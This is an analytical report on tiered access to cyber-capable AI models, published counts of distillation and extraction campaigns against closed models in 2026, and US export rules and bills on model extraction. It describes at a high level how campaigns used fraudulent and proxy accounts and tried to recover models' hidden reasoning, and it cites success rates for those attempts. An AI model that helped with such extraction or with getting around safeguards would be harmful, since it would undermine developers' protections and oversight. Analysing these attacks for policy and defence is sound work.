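OpenAI ran a trusted-access programme before Astra. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported in June that both companies were adopting selective access for their most capable cyber models. Anthropic does this by selling one model under two names. Claude Fable is the general version, with safeguards that block or limit risky work, and Claude Mythos is the version for approved users. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are "the same underlying model". For scientific research tasks, Fable customers get almost the same capability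 as approved Mythos users. Fable scored 74.6 percent on a test of these tasks and Mythos scored 75.3 percent, and Anthropic attributes such gaps to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene.

People can also benefit from a capability without being able to use the model. Since August, business customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's tool for checking code, have been able to have Mythos 5 scan their software. They receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs but cannot give the model their own instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this carries much less risk, since a malicious customer has no direct way to steer the model towards an attack.

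| Who | Can instruct the model directly | What they get from its cyber skills |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Glasswing partner using Mythos Preview | Yes | Finding flaws and testing attacks on their own systems |
| Tester with Astra's full cyber capabilities | Yes | Advanced cyber work |
| General Astra customer | Yes | No advanced cyber work |
| Fable 5 customer | Yes | No work that could serve attack as well as defence |
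| Claude Security customer | No | Flaws and suggested repairs for their own code |

The entries for general customers are accurate only while the safeguards work. Anyone who gets around a refusal gains the capability without opening a new account, so the number of accounts would not change. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that, to its knowledge, no developer yet had safeguards robust enough to release Mythos-level abilities to everyone. It announced Fable 5 a week later. Safeguards can also block too much, and Anthropic warns approved security professionals that its filters may still stop some permitted work.

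### Later widening of access

Access to Mythos models fluctuated after June. Mythos 5 succeeded the Preview, and a US government directive then suspended all access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 for "a set of US organizations". A running total of approved partners would have stayed at about 200 throughout, even while nobody outside Anthropic could use Mythos 5.

By August, Claude Security customers were receiving results from Mythos 5, and on 6 October Anthropic opened applications for the three tiers of its verification programme. OpenAI planned to widen access to Astra through a programme called Daybreak, with less restrictive cyber safeguards for those it admits.

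Counting organisations is also not enough to show who has a Mythos model after the October change, because independent researchers and people who hunt for software flaws can now apply for Defense Access as individuals. They need a government identity document and a paid Claude plan, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Their version has tighter cyber safeguards than the one for teams that test power grids, so adding the two groups together would give a total for the model but not for any one level of capability.

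## Counts of distillation campaigns against closed models in 2026

Published counts of distillation in 2026 range from 16,000 requests in one campaign to more than 151 million exchanges in another, and none measures how much a competitor's model learned. The developer of a closed model, one whose weights it keeps private, can log every request to its servers. To count distillation, it also has to work out who sent the requests and whether they trained a model on the answers, and that training happens on someone else's machines.

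### The published figures

Early in the year, Google reported that a single campaign had sent more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini model, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. In February, Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of the 16 million exchanges it reported (requests with the model's replies) to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. In an April memo, Michael Kratsios, the White House director of science and technology policy, described campaigns that used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*.

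On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory against six Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies accused them of using billions of tokens across millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave new figures for five Chinese companies and described two more without figures.

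On 30 September, OpenAI reported the July campaign against its models. Besides the user numbers, it counted 16,000 requests that matched an extraction pattern on 24 and 25 July. On 20 November it added that it now acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*.

| Publisher | Figure | Unit | Scope |
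| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google, early 2026 | over 100,000 | Requests | One campaign against Gemini |
| Anthropic, February | over 16 million | Exchanges | Three companies |
| Anthropic, February | about 24,000 | Fraudulent accounts | The same three companies |
| White House, April | tens of thousands | Proxy accounts | Campaigns against US models |
| NSA, FBI and CISA, September | billions | Tokens | Six companies since late 2024 |
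| Anthropic, September | about 190 million | Exchanges | Five companies, added up here |
| OpenAI, September | 16,000 | Requests matching a pattern | Two days in July |
| OpenAI, September | over 15,000 | Users | A cluster of related activity |
| OpenAI, November | thousands to tens of thousands a week | Accounts it acted against | Several campaigns |

### Obstacles to adding or ranking the figures

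Converting the agencies' token counts into Anthropic's exchange counts requires knowing how long the exchanges were. A billion tokens could be a million exchanges of 1,000 tokens or 20,000 exchanges of 50,000 tokens, a length that a long coding session can reach.

Figures in similar units may still cover different activity. Anthropic's February figures average about 670 exchanges per account, while OpenAI's 16,000 requests from just over 4,000 users average about four per user. The lower average doesn't show that OpenAI's users were less active, because the two companies counted different things. Anthropic counted all the exchanges it attributed to a campaign, while OpenAI counted only requests that matched one pattern on two days and excluded any others from the same users.

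Adding the figures would also count some activity twice. The agencies' advisory covers campaigns against Claude, so its exchanges probably overlap with Anthropic's. Anthropic's September report describes seven companies and the advisory names six, but five appear in both, so the total is eight. StepFun appears only in the advisory, and Xiaomi and SenseTime appear only in Anthropic's report.

Account counts are also hard to add up. Anthropic found that some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so a single account could be counted in three companies' totals. At 10,000 accounts a week, OpenAI's figure would add up to 260,000 over half a year of enforcement, but banned users open new accounts, so the same 10,000 people could be behind all of them.

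Anthropic's September figures are the most detailed, but they cover periods of different lengths. The daily averages here are calculated as if activity continued throughout each period.

| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
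| Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
| SenseTime | none given | | |
| MiniMax | none given | | |

Moonshot's total is almost twice DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek's daily average is more than three times Moonshot's. Neither ranking is reliable, since Anthropic may have chosen the 14 days because they were unusually busy. For comparison, Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, almost double its average.

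Comparing February with September is riskier still. DeepSeek's exchanges appear to have risen 80-fold, from 150,000 to 12.1 million, but Anthropic did not say what period the first figure covers, and it strengthened its detection software during the year. MiniMax had by far the largest total in February, but the September report gives no total for it. A chart of the two reports would show its activity falling to zero, although Anthropic accuses it of secretly running a resale service for American models.

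Xataka's *Anthropic ha pillado a China copiando Claude* reports that Moonshot passed its own customers' questions to Claude more than 23 million times, but that figure is Anthropic's total for all the distillation activity it attributes to Moonshot. Anthropic's only figure for forwarded customer questions is almost 300,000 in one ten-day period.

### Activity missing from the counts

Every published figure excludes undetected accounts. Toner (2026) told the Senate committee that leading American companies monitor and prevent misuse "with mixed success" and have to weigh prevention against easy access to their products. A company could catch more distillers by requiring identity documents from everyone, but it would lose honest customers who didn't want to provide them.

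Anthropic's September figures also cover only campaigns that it attributed "with high confidence" to particular companies in China. They leave out suspicious traffic that it detected but could not trace to a company, and any campaign from another country. Anthropic's definition of illicit distillation requires a covert campaign on an industrial scale, so a small company that openly trained on a few thousand answers would not count either.

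The gap between blocked and attributed accounts could be large. Xataka reports that Anthropic blocked 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, a figure that is not specific to distillation. In the September report, the account numbers for Moonshot, Zhipu, Xiaomi and Alibaba's first group of accounts add up to about 12,000, roughly a thousandth as many. Most of the other blocked accounts were presumably used for spam, fraud or resale, but some may have supplied training data before an automated system closed them and nobody had reason to investigate further.

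The strict attribution rule may explain a disagreement between Anthropic and the government. According to CyberScoop, the agencies list Anthropic's Fable 5 among 18 American models that Moonshot distilled. Anthropic's September report mentions only one distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos models, and the attempt on Fable it describes came from Zhipu. The agencies may have had other evidence, or Anthropic may have seen the same traffic without being sure who sent it.

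Distillation through resellers is harder to attribute because many customers share a reseller's accounts. Developers also see less of how their models are used on other companies' clouds. The advisory describes outside services that pass on requests without the data needed to identify the sender, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that OpenAI had to work with outside providers to disrupt some of the accounts used in the July campaign. OpenAI next had to give partner-hosted versions of its models the same protections as its own products. Until it did, detection was probably weaker on partners' platforms, so a low count there would be poor evidence that little distillation took place.

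The counts capture purchased conversation logs least of all. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought users' exchanges with Claude from data vendors and included them in its training data. Those users may have been ordinary programmers using a third-party application, and the purchase left no trace on Anthropic's servers.

Counting requests to a model misses the resale of its answers. Suppose a reseller saves a million exchanges and sells a full copy to each of five AI companies. At first, the developer counts no distillation. If it later finds out about the reseller and adds all of its traffic, it reports a million exchanges, although the buyers have obtained five million in total.

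Another limit of OpenAI's July figures is that they cover only attempts to obtain the model's protected reasoning, the intermediate working that OpenAI hides from users. They leave out anyone who collected only final answers during the same two days, although OpenAI's research suggests that those answers can also be valuable training material.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost

Leaving out distilled data also understates the cost of building a model. DeepSeek became famous partly for a reported training cost of $5.6 million, which many took as evidence that a frontier model could be built very cheaply. According to The Next Web, the three agencies say the figure excludes the cost of data obtained through malicious distillation.

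The effect on the total depends on which cost is counted. The price of the answers might be small. If DeepSeek had paid a hypothetical one dollar for each of the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic counted in February, the bill would have been $150,000, less than 3 percent of $5.6 million. That calculation covers only detected use of Claude. The agencies also accuse DeepSeek of distilling models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, and the exchanges Anthropic counted may have been used for a different DeepSeek model. DeepSeek could also have paid less than the market price, since Anthropic says that proxy services often run on stolen credit cards and API keys.

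The cost of making the teacher model is a much larger omission. A student's developer does not pay it, but the teacher's answers would not exist without that spending. Leaving it out is reasonable for estimating what DeepSeek spent, but misleading for estimating what a company would need to spend to reach the same level without another company's model to learn from.

The claim that distillers match American models cheaply has the same weakness. Kratsios said that foreign developers can release models that "appear to match" American capabilities at a fraction of the cost (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). No one can check that statement without a list of the costs and tests.

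### How much capability moved

OpenAI tested whether a student model learns more from a teacher model's hidden reasoning than from what users can see. It began each training run with the same pretrained student. One version learned from the teacher's final answers, summaries of its reasoning and its interactions with tools. The other had access to the teacher's exact reasoning traces, which are the complete text of its intermediate steps. The teacher's work came from programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks, according to OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026).

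The student with the exact traces usually performed better after the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked examples. OpenAI then trained both students further with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. After that, the student with the exact traces led only at the largest inference budget tested, where a model could use the most computing power while working on a task. The student trained on visible content did better at smaller budgets.

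Asianet Newsable reports that the advantage persists "at higher inference budgets" but omits the reversal at lower ones. OpenAI still concludes that protecting a model's reasoning may limit the transfer of cyber capabilities. The result supports that conclusion for someone who can use a lot of computing power on each task, but it suggests that for everyone else the visible answers are at least as good a starting point once further training is complete.

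Both students in the experiment learned from the teacher, so the difference between them shows only what the exact traces added, not how much capability distillation transfers overall. Estimating the whole effect would require a third student that received the same amount of training on data from other sources. The gap between that student and the student trained on the visible content would show what a competitor gains from ordinary answers.

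The two students' results also show why the number of exchanges is a poor proxy for learning. Which student did better depended on the type of material, the later training and the inference budget, and a count of exchanges includes none of these. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that computing power for training also matters. Two companies could therefore collect the same million answers and end up with very different models.

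CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, explains that developers can also target specific skills by choosing which prompts to send and how many of each. A hundred thousand difficult programming problems with good solutions could teach a coding model more than ten million requests for holiday plans.

A count of answers can also understate how much training they support. A Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese documents, summarised in Clubic's *Privée de puces NVIDIA, la Chine fait travailler ChatGPT et Claude*, describes a 2024 paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and used a cheaper OpenAI model to translate them. This gave them 10,750 examples in two languages, which they used to train a 72-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that a team can pay for an answer once,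 save it and use it in several training runs.

Many of the counted exchanges did not supply new answers to learn from. Anthropic attributed more than 3 million exchanges over ten days in June to Zhipu, and most of them were used to clean up material that Zhipu had already collected. In the February campaigns, DeepSeek used Claude partly to grade answers. Grading and cleaning can improve a student model, but these exchanges don't necessarily become training examples.

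Other requests failed. Anthropic rejected the vast majority of one series of more than 12,000 attempts to obtain Claude's reasoning. OpenAI did not give a success rate for its 16,000 requests in July. In its later internal tests, automated attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2 percent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with new ones. At the first rate, 16,000 attempts would produce about 8,600 successes, and at the second, 32, but the count of attempts would be the same. Real attempts may succeed more or less often than the ones OpenAI tested.

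Anthropic says its own research found that distillation can bring significant gains in coding, reasoning and tool use with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. Alibaba collected about six times as many exchanges as Moonshot, but it may not have gained six times as much, since the later exchanges may have taught its models little that was new.

According to Anthropic, a model trained on another model's outputs can gain dangerous biological or cyber skills even when its training data contains little about those subjects, because general reasoning carries over. A developer that sorted exchanges by topic and counted only those about computer attacks would therefore miss part of what a competitor's model could learn about such attacks.

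Even informed sources disagree about how much Chinese companies owe to distillation. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason they have narrowed the gap, according to HK01's *封殺晶片反成催化劑*. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said advances in engineering, algorithms and model design mattered just as much. Xataka mentions experts who doubt that distillation alone explains how quickly Qwen, Kimi and DeepSeek have advanced.

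The second view fits the evidence better. Clubic notes that distillation does not transfer all of a teacher model's abilities or remove the need for computing power, so a company that relied on it still had to do much of the work itself. Distillation may still have saved these companies a lot of time, but the published figures can't be used to estimate how much, however large the counts are.

### Denials, private logs and ordinary customers

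China's embassy called the claims in the April memo "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. After the September advisory, embassy spokesman Liu Chang called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. The Next Web reports that none of the six companies answered requests for comment on the advisory.

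In talks with American officials in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard method of developing AI and said they were willing to act if it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but they made no specific commitment, according to HK01.

In July, Moonshot denied that its Kimi K3 model came from distillation, Tom's Hardware reports. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thought that month that it was too soon to judge whether Moonshot had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. OpenAI later linked the core of the July campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but said it was unclear whether everyone involved belonged to one group. Moonshot's denial covered only K3, so it and OpenAI's finding could both be true. People associated with Moonshot could have tried to extract reasoning from OpenAI's models without the company using it to build K3.

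Outsiders can't check the developers' claims because the developers have not published their logs. Anthropic says that network addresses and information attached to requests helped it trace the February campaigns, and it claims to have traced some DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers. Readers have to trust Anthropic on this, although it competes with the accused and cites the campaigns to argue for limits on chip exports to China. Developers also have good reasons to keep the logs private, since the logs contain customers' names, business documents and working passwords, some of them from people who thought they were using a Chinese model.

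Anthropic, OpenAI and the three agencies all name Moonshot, which makes the accusations more credible, though perhaps not by as much as it seems. If the agencies relied partly on the two companies' data, their advisory is not independent confirmation. The papers by Chinese authors that Reuters found are stronger evidence of training on American models' answers, because they describe it openly, but they do not show that anyone used fraudulent accounts.

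Nathan Lambert, co-author of *The ATOM Report*, argues more broadly that the alarm over distillation conflates an ordinary technique with abuse. According to CNAS, OpenAI and other companies offer customers tools for authorised distillation. The agencies acknowledge that distillation has legitimate uses but call the Chinese companies' activities aggressive, malicious and industrial in scale.

Lambert's distinction matters for counting because fraud and distillation can occur separately. A programmer in China who uses a reseller's fraudulent account to write code breaks Anthropic's rules without training anything. A university researcher who pays for an account under her own name and trains a small model on the answers may break the terms of use without any fraud. An "attack" count that includes both cases measures neither fraud nor distillation. The distinction also affects policy, since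 bills in Congress would set their own legal definitions of the practice.

His criticism applies less well to the worst cases in Anthropic's September report. If the report is correct, Alibaba used thousands of fraudulent accounts and trained three generations of Qwen on the results, which is both fraud and distillation. Blurring the two is a greater problem in totals like the White House's "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", because readers can't tell how many of the accounts supplied training data.

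Even counts of genuine campaigns include requests from ordinary people seeking answers. Moonshot forwarded customers' questions to Claude and saved "at least a portion" of the exchanges for training, but Anthropic doesn't say how large that portion was. Any requests Moonshot didn't save were unauthorised use of Claude but did not contribute to distillation.

False positives could also make up a large share of any count based on individual accounts. Suppose 10,000 of a service's 10 million accounts belong to distillers. A detector that catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other accounts would flag 9,000 distiller accounts and 9,990 ordinary ones, so more than half would be false positives. Developers reduce this risk by looking for coordinated behaviour across many accounts, but they haven't published their error rates.

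Broad signals increase the risk of mistaking ordinary use for distillation. A time zone alone, for example, is almost no evidence of whether someone is training a model. Xataka reports that in March Anthropic quietly introduced a system that looked for signs such as Chinese time zones and links to Chinese AI companies, then withdrew it after a researcher discovered it.

The agencies recommend that developers subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers without telling them, which would make such errors harder to find, although they also suggest informing legitimate researchers. The Next Web objects that every mistake would leave an ordinary customer with worse answers and no way to know. These mistakes would also stay in the count. When a customer successfully appeals the loss of an account, the developer has a reason to remove that account from its total, but a customer who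 never learns of the suspicion can't appeal.

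## What US law treats as a transferred or extracted model

US export rules and the bills now before Congress each cover only some of the ways a competitor can obtain a frontier model or its abilities. An export rule from January 2025 controlled the movement of closed weights but not use of the models through an API. Two bills introduced in 2026 target competitors who collect a model's answers, but they probably don't cover anyone who steals the weights.

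### Category 4E091

In 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule added the weights of the most advanced closed models to the list of items that may need an export licence. The new entry, 4E091, covered "'Parameters' for an artificial intelligence model trained utilizing 10²⁶ or more 'operations'".

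The rule defined parameters as "any value learned during training", which includes the weights. It counted operations in the main training run and in any later training, such as fine-tuning, but not in collecting and curating data. In the rule's example, a single-layer network with N parameters takes 6N operations for each piece of training data, so D pieces take 6ND. Under this formula, which is only approximate for language models, a model with one trillion parameters reaches 10²⁶ operations after training on about 17 trillion tokens.

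Companies needed a licence to export these weights, to send them from one foreign country to another, or to transfer them within a foreign country. The requirement applied worldwide and also covered models that foreign companies had trained abroad with advanced chips subject to US controls.

A large exception covered companies headquartered in the United States or 18 partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan. They could receive the weights without a licence if they stored them in a facility that met certain security standards. The facility could not be in Macau or in a group of countries that includes China and Russia. The government would normally refuse a licence to companies based anywhere else. The rule was this strict because a single leaked copy could spread around the world.

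A count of licences would have missed stolen copies of weights and transfers made under the licence exception. A company using the exception for large chip shipments had to send the government a certificate from the buyer, but the rule had no such requirement for weights. A US developer could therefore have copied a model to ten data centres in partner countries without applying for a licence or filing that certificate.

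### What fell outside the category

Published weights were exempt, no matter how much computing power their developers had used. At the time, the Bureau of Industry and Security knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also judged that, for now, the benefits of open weights to small companies, safety researchers and others outweighed the risks.

The rule also exempted closed models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, but the effective threshold could rise above that number. This was because it exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best published model using the most efficient published methods. If a new open-weight release raised that requirement from 10²⁶ to 4 × 10²⁶ operations, closed models trained with an amount between the two would no longer be controlled. The number of controlled transfers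 could then fall even if companies kept sending the same files.

The bureau made this exemption because it reasoned that nobody would bother to divert a closed model when a better one was free to download. That makes sense for general ability, but the rule compared models by an aggregate of widely used benchmarks. The weights of a closed model that matched an open one on average would have left the category even if the closed model was much better at finding software flaws.

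Some models derived from published ones were also exempt. A company that trained a published model further lost the exemption only if

additional operations > the higher of 2.5 × 10²⁵ and 25% of B.

Suppose a published model took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train and B is 6 × 10²⁵. A quarter of B is 1.5 × 10²⁵, so the limit is 2.5 × 10²⁵. A company that adds 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations exceeds 10²⁶ in total but keeps the exemption. A company that adds 3 × 10²⁵ loses the exemption, and its new weights fall under 4E091. The bureau's introduction to the rule gives the fixed limit as 2 × 10²⁵, which would have denied the first company the exemption too, but the regulation itself has the higher number.

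Showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States can count as a "deemed export" to that person's country. For 4E091, the rule exempted "permanent regular employees" of companies based in the United States or one of the 18 partners. A Chinese citizen on the permanent staff of a laboratory in San Francisco could therefore work with the weights without a licence, but the exemption did not allow that employee to take a copy to Beijing.

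The regulation contained no separate exemption for API use and did not need one, because it controlled parameters, which API customers never receive. The bureau's introduction confirms this reading, describing applications and APIs as access "for which this rule imposes no new restrictions". A foreign customer's API requests to a controlled model would not have counted as transfers under 4E091, regardless of how many the customer sent.

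### How the rule treated distilled models

The export rule accounted for distillation in measuring a student model's size. If more than ten percent of the student's training operations used unpublished data from a single teacher model, the student's developer had to add the operations used to generate that data. If the teacher's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train the teacher.

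Suppose a student model takes 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and a fifth of those operations use unpublished answers from a closed teacher model that took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train. The student's total is then at least 3.2 × 10²⁶, well above the basic threshold. If only a twentieth of the student's training had used those answers, its total would have stayed at 2 × 10²⁵.

The rule treated answers the same however the developer had obtained them. Purchased conversation logs counted just as answers from fraudulent accounts did, provided nobody had published them. The rule therefore covered purchased logs, which AI companies' own counts of distillation mostly miss.

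But it controlled only the export or transfer of the student's weights, not the distillation. A laboratory could also escape the control by publishing the student's weights, as DeepSeek and Alibaba do with many of their models. Companies could classify their own models, so the government would often have relied on a distiller to disclose where its training data came from.

### Eighteen months between announcement and rescission

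Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Days before, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by the agency that audits the government for Congress, notes that one version of the press release said the department had "announced" a rescission and the other said it had "initiated" one. The department told GAO that it had only begun the process.

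In February 2026 the Commerce Department sent other agencies a draft replacement rule on chip exports, then withdrew it on 13 March, according to CNA's *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*. On 12 May, a year after the announcement, GAO found that the original rule was still legally in effect and that the policy of not enforcing it was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress.

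The law firm Pillsbury said that exporters of covered weights were left to judge the risk for themselves, and noted that export law has a five-year limitation period. If a company had sent such weights abroad without a required licence in June 2026, a lawyer reading the regulations could have counted a violation, but official records would probably have shown none because of the department's enforcement policy.

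The department issued a formal rescission in mid-November 2026, as part of a new rule on remote access to advanced chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the new rule takes effect on publication in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, which had not happened by 18 November. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) gives 19 November as the expected date. If the rule was published, 4E091 is no longer in force, because the new rule removes the regulations that implemented the AI Diffusion Rule. The earlier rule "has never been enforced", according to the new rule's text as reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*.

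For chips, the department has moved from counting transfers towards counting use. It used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider shipped nothing to the customer. Under the new rule, exporters need a licence to supply chips to data centres that offer more than a set amount of computing power to certain customers, including Chinese companies. The Vanguard USA cites an estimate that the limit equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. API use of a model fell outside 4E091 for a similar reason, but the new restrictions that WilmerHale and Legal 500 describe cover chips and servers, not API use.

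### H.R. 8283 and the model extraction attack

Michael Kratsios of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a memo, officially NSTM-4, in April 2026. Michelle Lopes Maldonado, in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, an article for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, says the memo designated foreign distillation campaigns a national security threat. Legislation would go further by defining an attack and authorising penalties for it.

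The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 8283, defines a model extraction attack as the "unauthorized extracting of a closed-source AI model's capabilities" to copy, develop, train or improve another model. At least one of three further conditions must apply:

- The querying gets around access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions.
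- It uses fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials.
- It breaks terms of use that specifically prohibit using the model's outputs to train or improve another model.

Investigators may infer the purpose of the queries from circumstances such as their volume and timing and the coordinated use of several accounts. Training is not an attack if it complies with the terms of use or the owner has authorised it.

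The target must be a closed-source model, meaning that its owner keeps the weights private and controls access through contracts and its own interfaces. The owner must be a US person, which includes American companies. Unlike the export rule, the bill has no threshold for computing power, so extraction from a small closed chatbot counts, as does extraction from a frontier model.

The limit to foreign attackers comes from a separate definition, "entity of concern". This includes foreign people and companies based in or controlled from China, Russia or another designated country of concern. It also includes any other foreign person or entity that carries out or attempts a model extraction attack. A French company would qualify if it extracted a US model's capabilities, even though France is not a country of concern.

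Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the Secretary of State would have to assess which entities of concern had carried out such attacks. The Secretary would also have to identify foreign providers of fraudulent accounts and, as far as possible, give the number of attempted attacks in the previous two calendar years.

The bill's assessment would provide an official count, but the bill doesn't define what counts as one attempt, so Anthropic's February accusations could count as three attempts or as 24,000. The assessment would also depend on what developers chose to disclose, because the bill makes both their participation in the consultation and their later sharing of information voluntary.

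The Secretary of State would also publish an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" online, naming the individuals and entities that the assessments identified as having carried out or directed attacks in the past year. A company whose only campaign ended 18 months earlier could therefore appear in the assessment but not on the list. Someone who only sold fraudulent accounts would also not be listed, though the government could still sanction the seller, for example by freezing property in the United States and restricting access to American exports.

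Maldonado reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved H.R. 8283 unanimously, which is the latest reported step. The definitions given here are from the version introduced on 15 April, and the committee may have amended the bill before approving it.

### The Senate's BLADE Act

The BLADE Act has similar aims. Two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced it on 5 August, according to *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act* (Office of Senator Bill Hagerty, 2026). It would direct the government to identify and publicly expose foreign entities behind extraction attacks and to work with industry on detection. It would also authorise export controls and financial sanctions against those entities.

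The press release says such attacks "typically" circumvent technical controls, use fraudulent or unauthorised credentials and violate terms of use. These features are close to the three conditions in the U.S. House of Representatives bill, but the House bill requires only one of them, while the press release joins them with "and". If the Senate definition required all three, far fewer attacks would count. The word "typically" suggests that the senators' staff were describing common features of attacks, not setting a legal test.

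The BLADE Act has been introduced, and no later step has been reported. Both bills lapse unless Congress passes them before its current term ends in early January 2027.

### Four events under the three texts

The table applies each text to the same events to show how the texts differ. The column for 4E091 assumes the rule was still in force. The last column is less certain than the others because it relies on the sponsors' description of the BLADE Act.

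| Event | 4E091 | H.R. 8283 as introduced | BLADE Act as described |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Someone copies closed frontier weights to a foreign server | Yes, if the model is above the threshold | Probably not | Probably not |
| Someone abroad downloads open weights | No | No | Probably not |
| A foreign laboratory trains on purchased logs of a closed US model | Not the training, but possibly a later export of the student's weights | Unclear | Unclear |
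| A US company distils a US rival's closed model | No, unless it exports a student that qualifies | No | No |

H.R. 8283 probably doesn't cover copied weights because its three conditions describe "such querying", and copying a file involves no queries. But the definition never mentions querying before that phrase, and an opening statement in the bill lists weights among what attackers acquire, so the State Department might read the definition more broadly. If it did not, and 4E091 is gone, none of the three texts would count the theft of a frontier model's weights. Other laws against hacking and trade-secret theft would still apply, as would state and EU duties to report such thefts.

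Whether training on purchased logs counts as an attack depends largely on who queried the model and why. If ordinary programmers used the model for their own work and an application later sold their conversations, they were not querying it to train a competitor, and the laboratory that bought the logs for that purpose sent no queries. The case for an attack is stronger if a reseller used fraudulent accounts to collect answers specifically for sale to AI companies. Even then, the government would have to treat the reseller's queries and the laboratory's training as parts of one attack.

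A US company that distils a rival's model against its terms of use could meet the bill's definition of a model extraction attack. But the assessment and the public list would leave it out because it is not a foreign entity. That makes sense for a bill about foreign adversaries, but it means the official number of attacks would not measure how often companies copy closed US models.

### Whether the definition is too broad

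Maldonado supports H.R. 8283 but argues that its definition of an attack depends too heavily on terms of service. These are private contracts that differ between companies, change often and prohibit some conduct that poses little or no security risk. She wants Congress to limit the definition to intentional account fraud combined with a systematic effort to extract capabilities.

Her objection is especially strong for comparisons over time. Suppose a developer allows customers to train models on its outputs, and 50 foreign companies do so. If the developer then prohibits the practice and the companies continue, the number of attackers rises from zero to 50. A rival that still allows the practice would record none, even if the same companies trained on its outputs in the same way.

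The bill is narrower than her criticism suggests. Its third condition requires breaking a term of service that specifically prohibits training or improving other models. The attacker must also intend to train or improve another model, so a foreign customer who shares a password to write emails is not covered.

But the remaining scope is wide. Suppose a doctoral student in Paris opens an account in her own name and trains a small model on a few hundred answers, in breach of the developer's terms. Under the bill, she would be a foreign person who has carried out an attack, and if the assessment identified her, she would belong on the public list. The government would not have to impose sanctions on her, but the listing alone could damage her career.

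A narrower definition would miss some serious cases. A foreign laboratory could pay for accounts under its real name in a country where the model is available, then collect millions of answers for training. This would break the terms of use without involving account fraud. Purchased logs would also be harder to cover, because the buyer needs no account.

Suppose that in one year 60 foreign laboratories extract capabilities on a large scale through fraudulent accounts, 20 do so through honest accounts, and 10 buy logs from ordinary users. In the same year, 400 foreign students break the same terms by asking a few hundred questions each. Assuming that every case is detected and that the purchased logs fall outside H.R. 8283, the bill's definition would cover 480 attackers, 400 of them students. Maldonado's definition would cover only the 60 laboratories that used fraudulent accounts, leaving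 out a third of the laboratories.

The narrower definition seems better for sanctions because a mistake could badly harm an innocent person or company. There is less reason for the assessment to exclude laboratories that used honest accounts. Congress could keep the broad definition for the assessment, with fraud, breaches of terms and purchased data reported separately, and reserve the public list for large-scale fraud.

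Maldonado also objects to the evidence behind the list, which would probably come from AI companies' own disclosures without independent verification. She proposes publishing a summary of the evidence for each name. As introduced, the bill does not require one, and it prohibits the State Department from publishing a developer's confidential information without the developer's permission. A laboratory could therefore be listed because of logs that neither it nor the public has seen.

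## Models in use inside the developer before release

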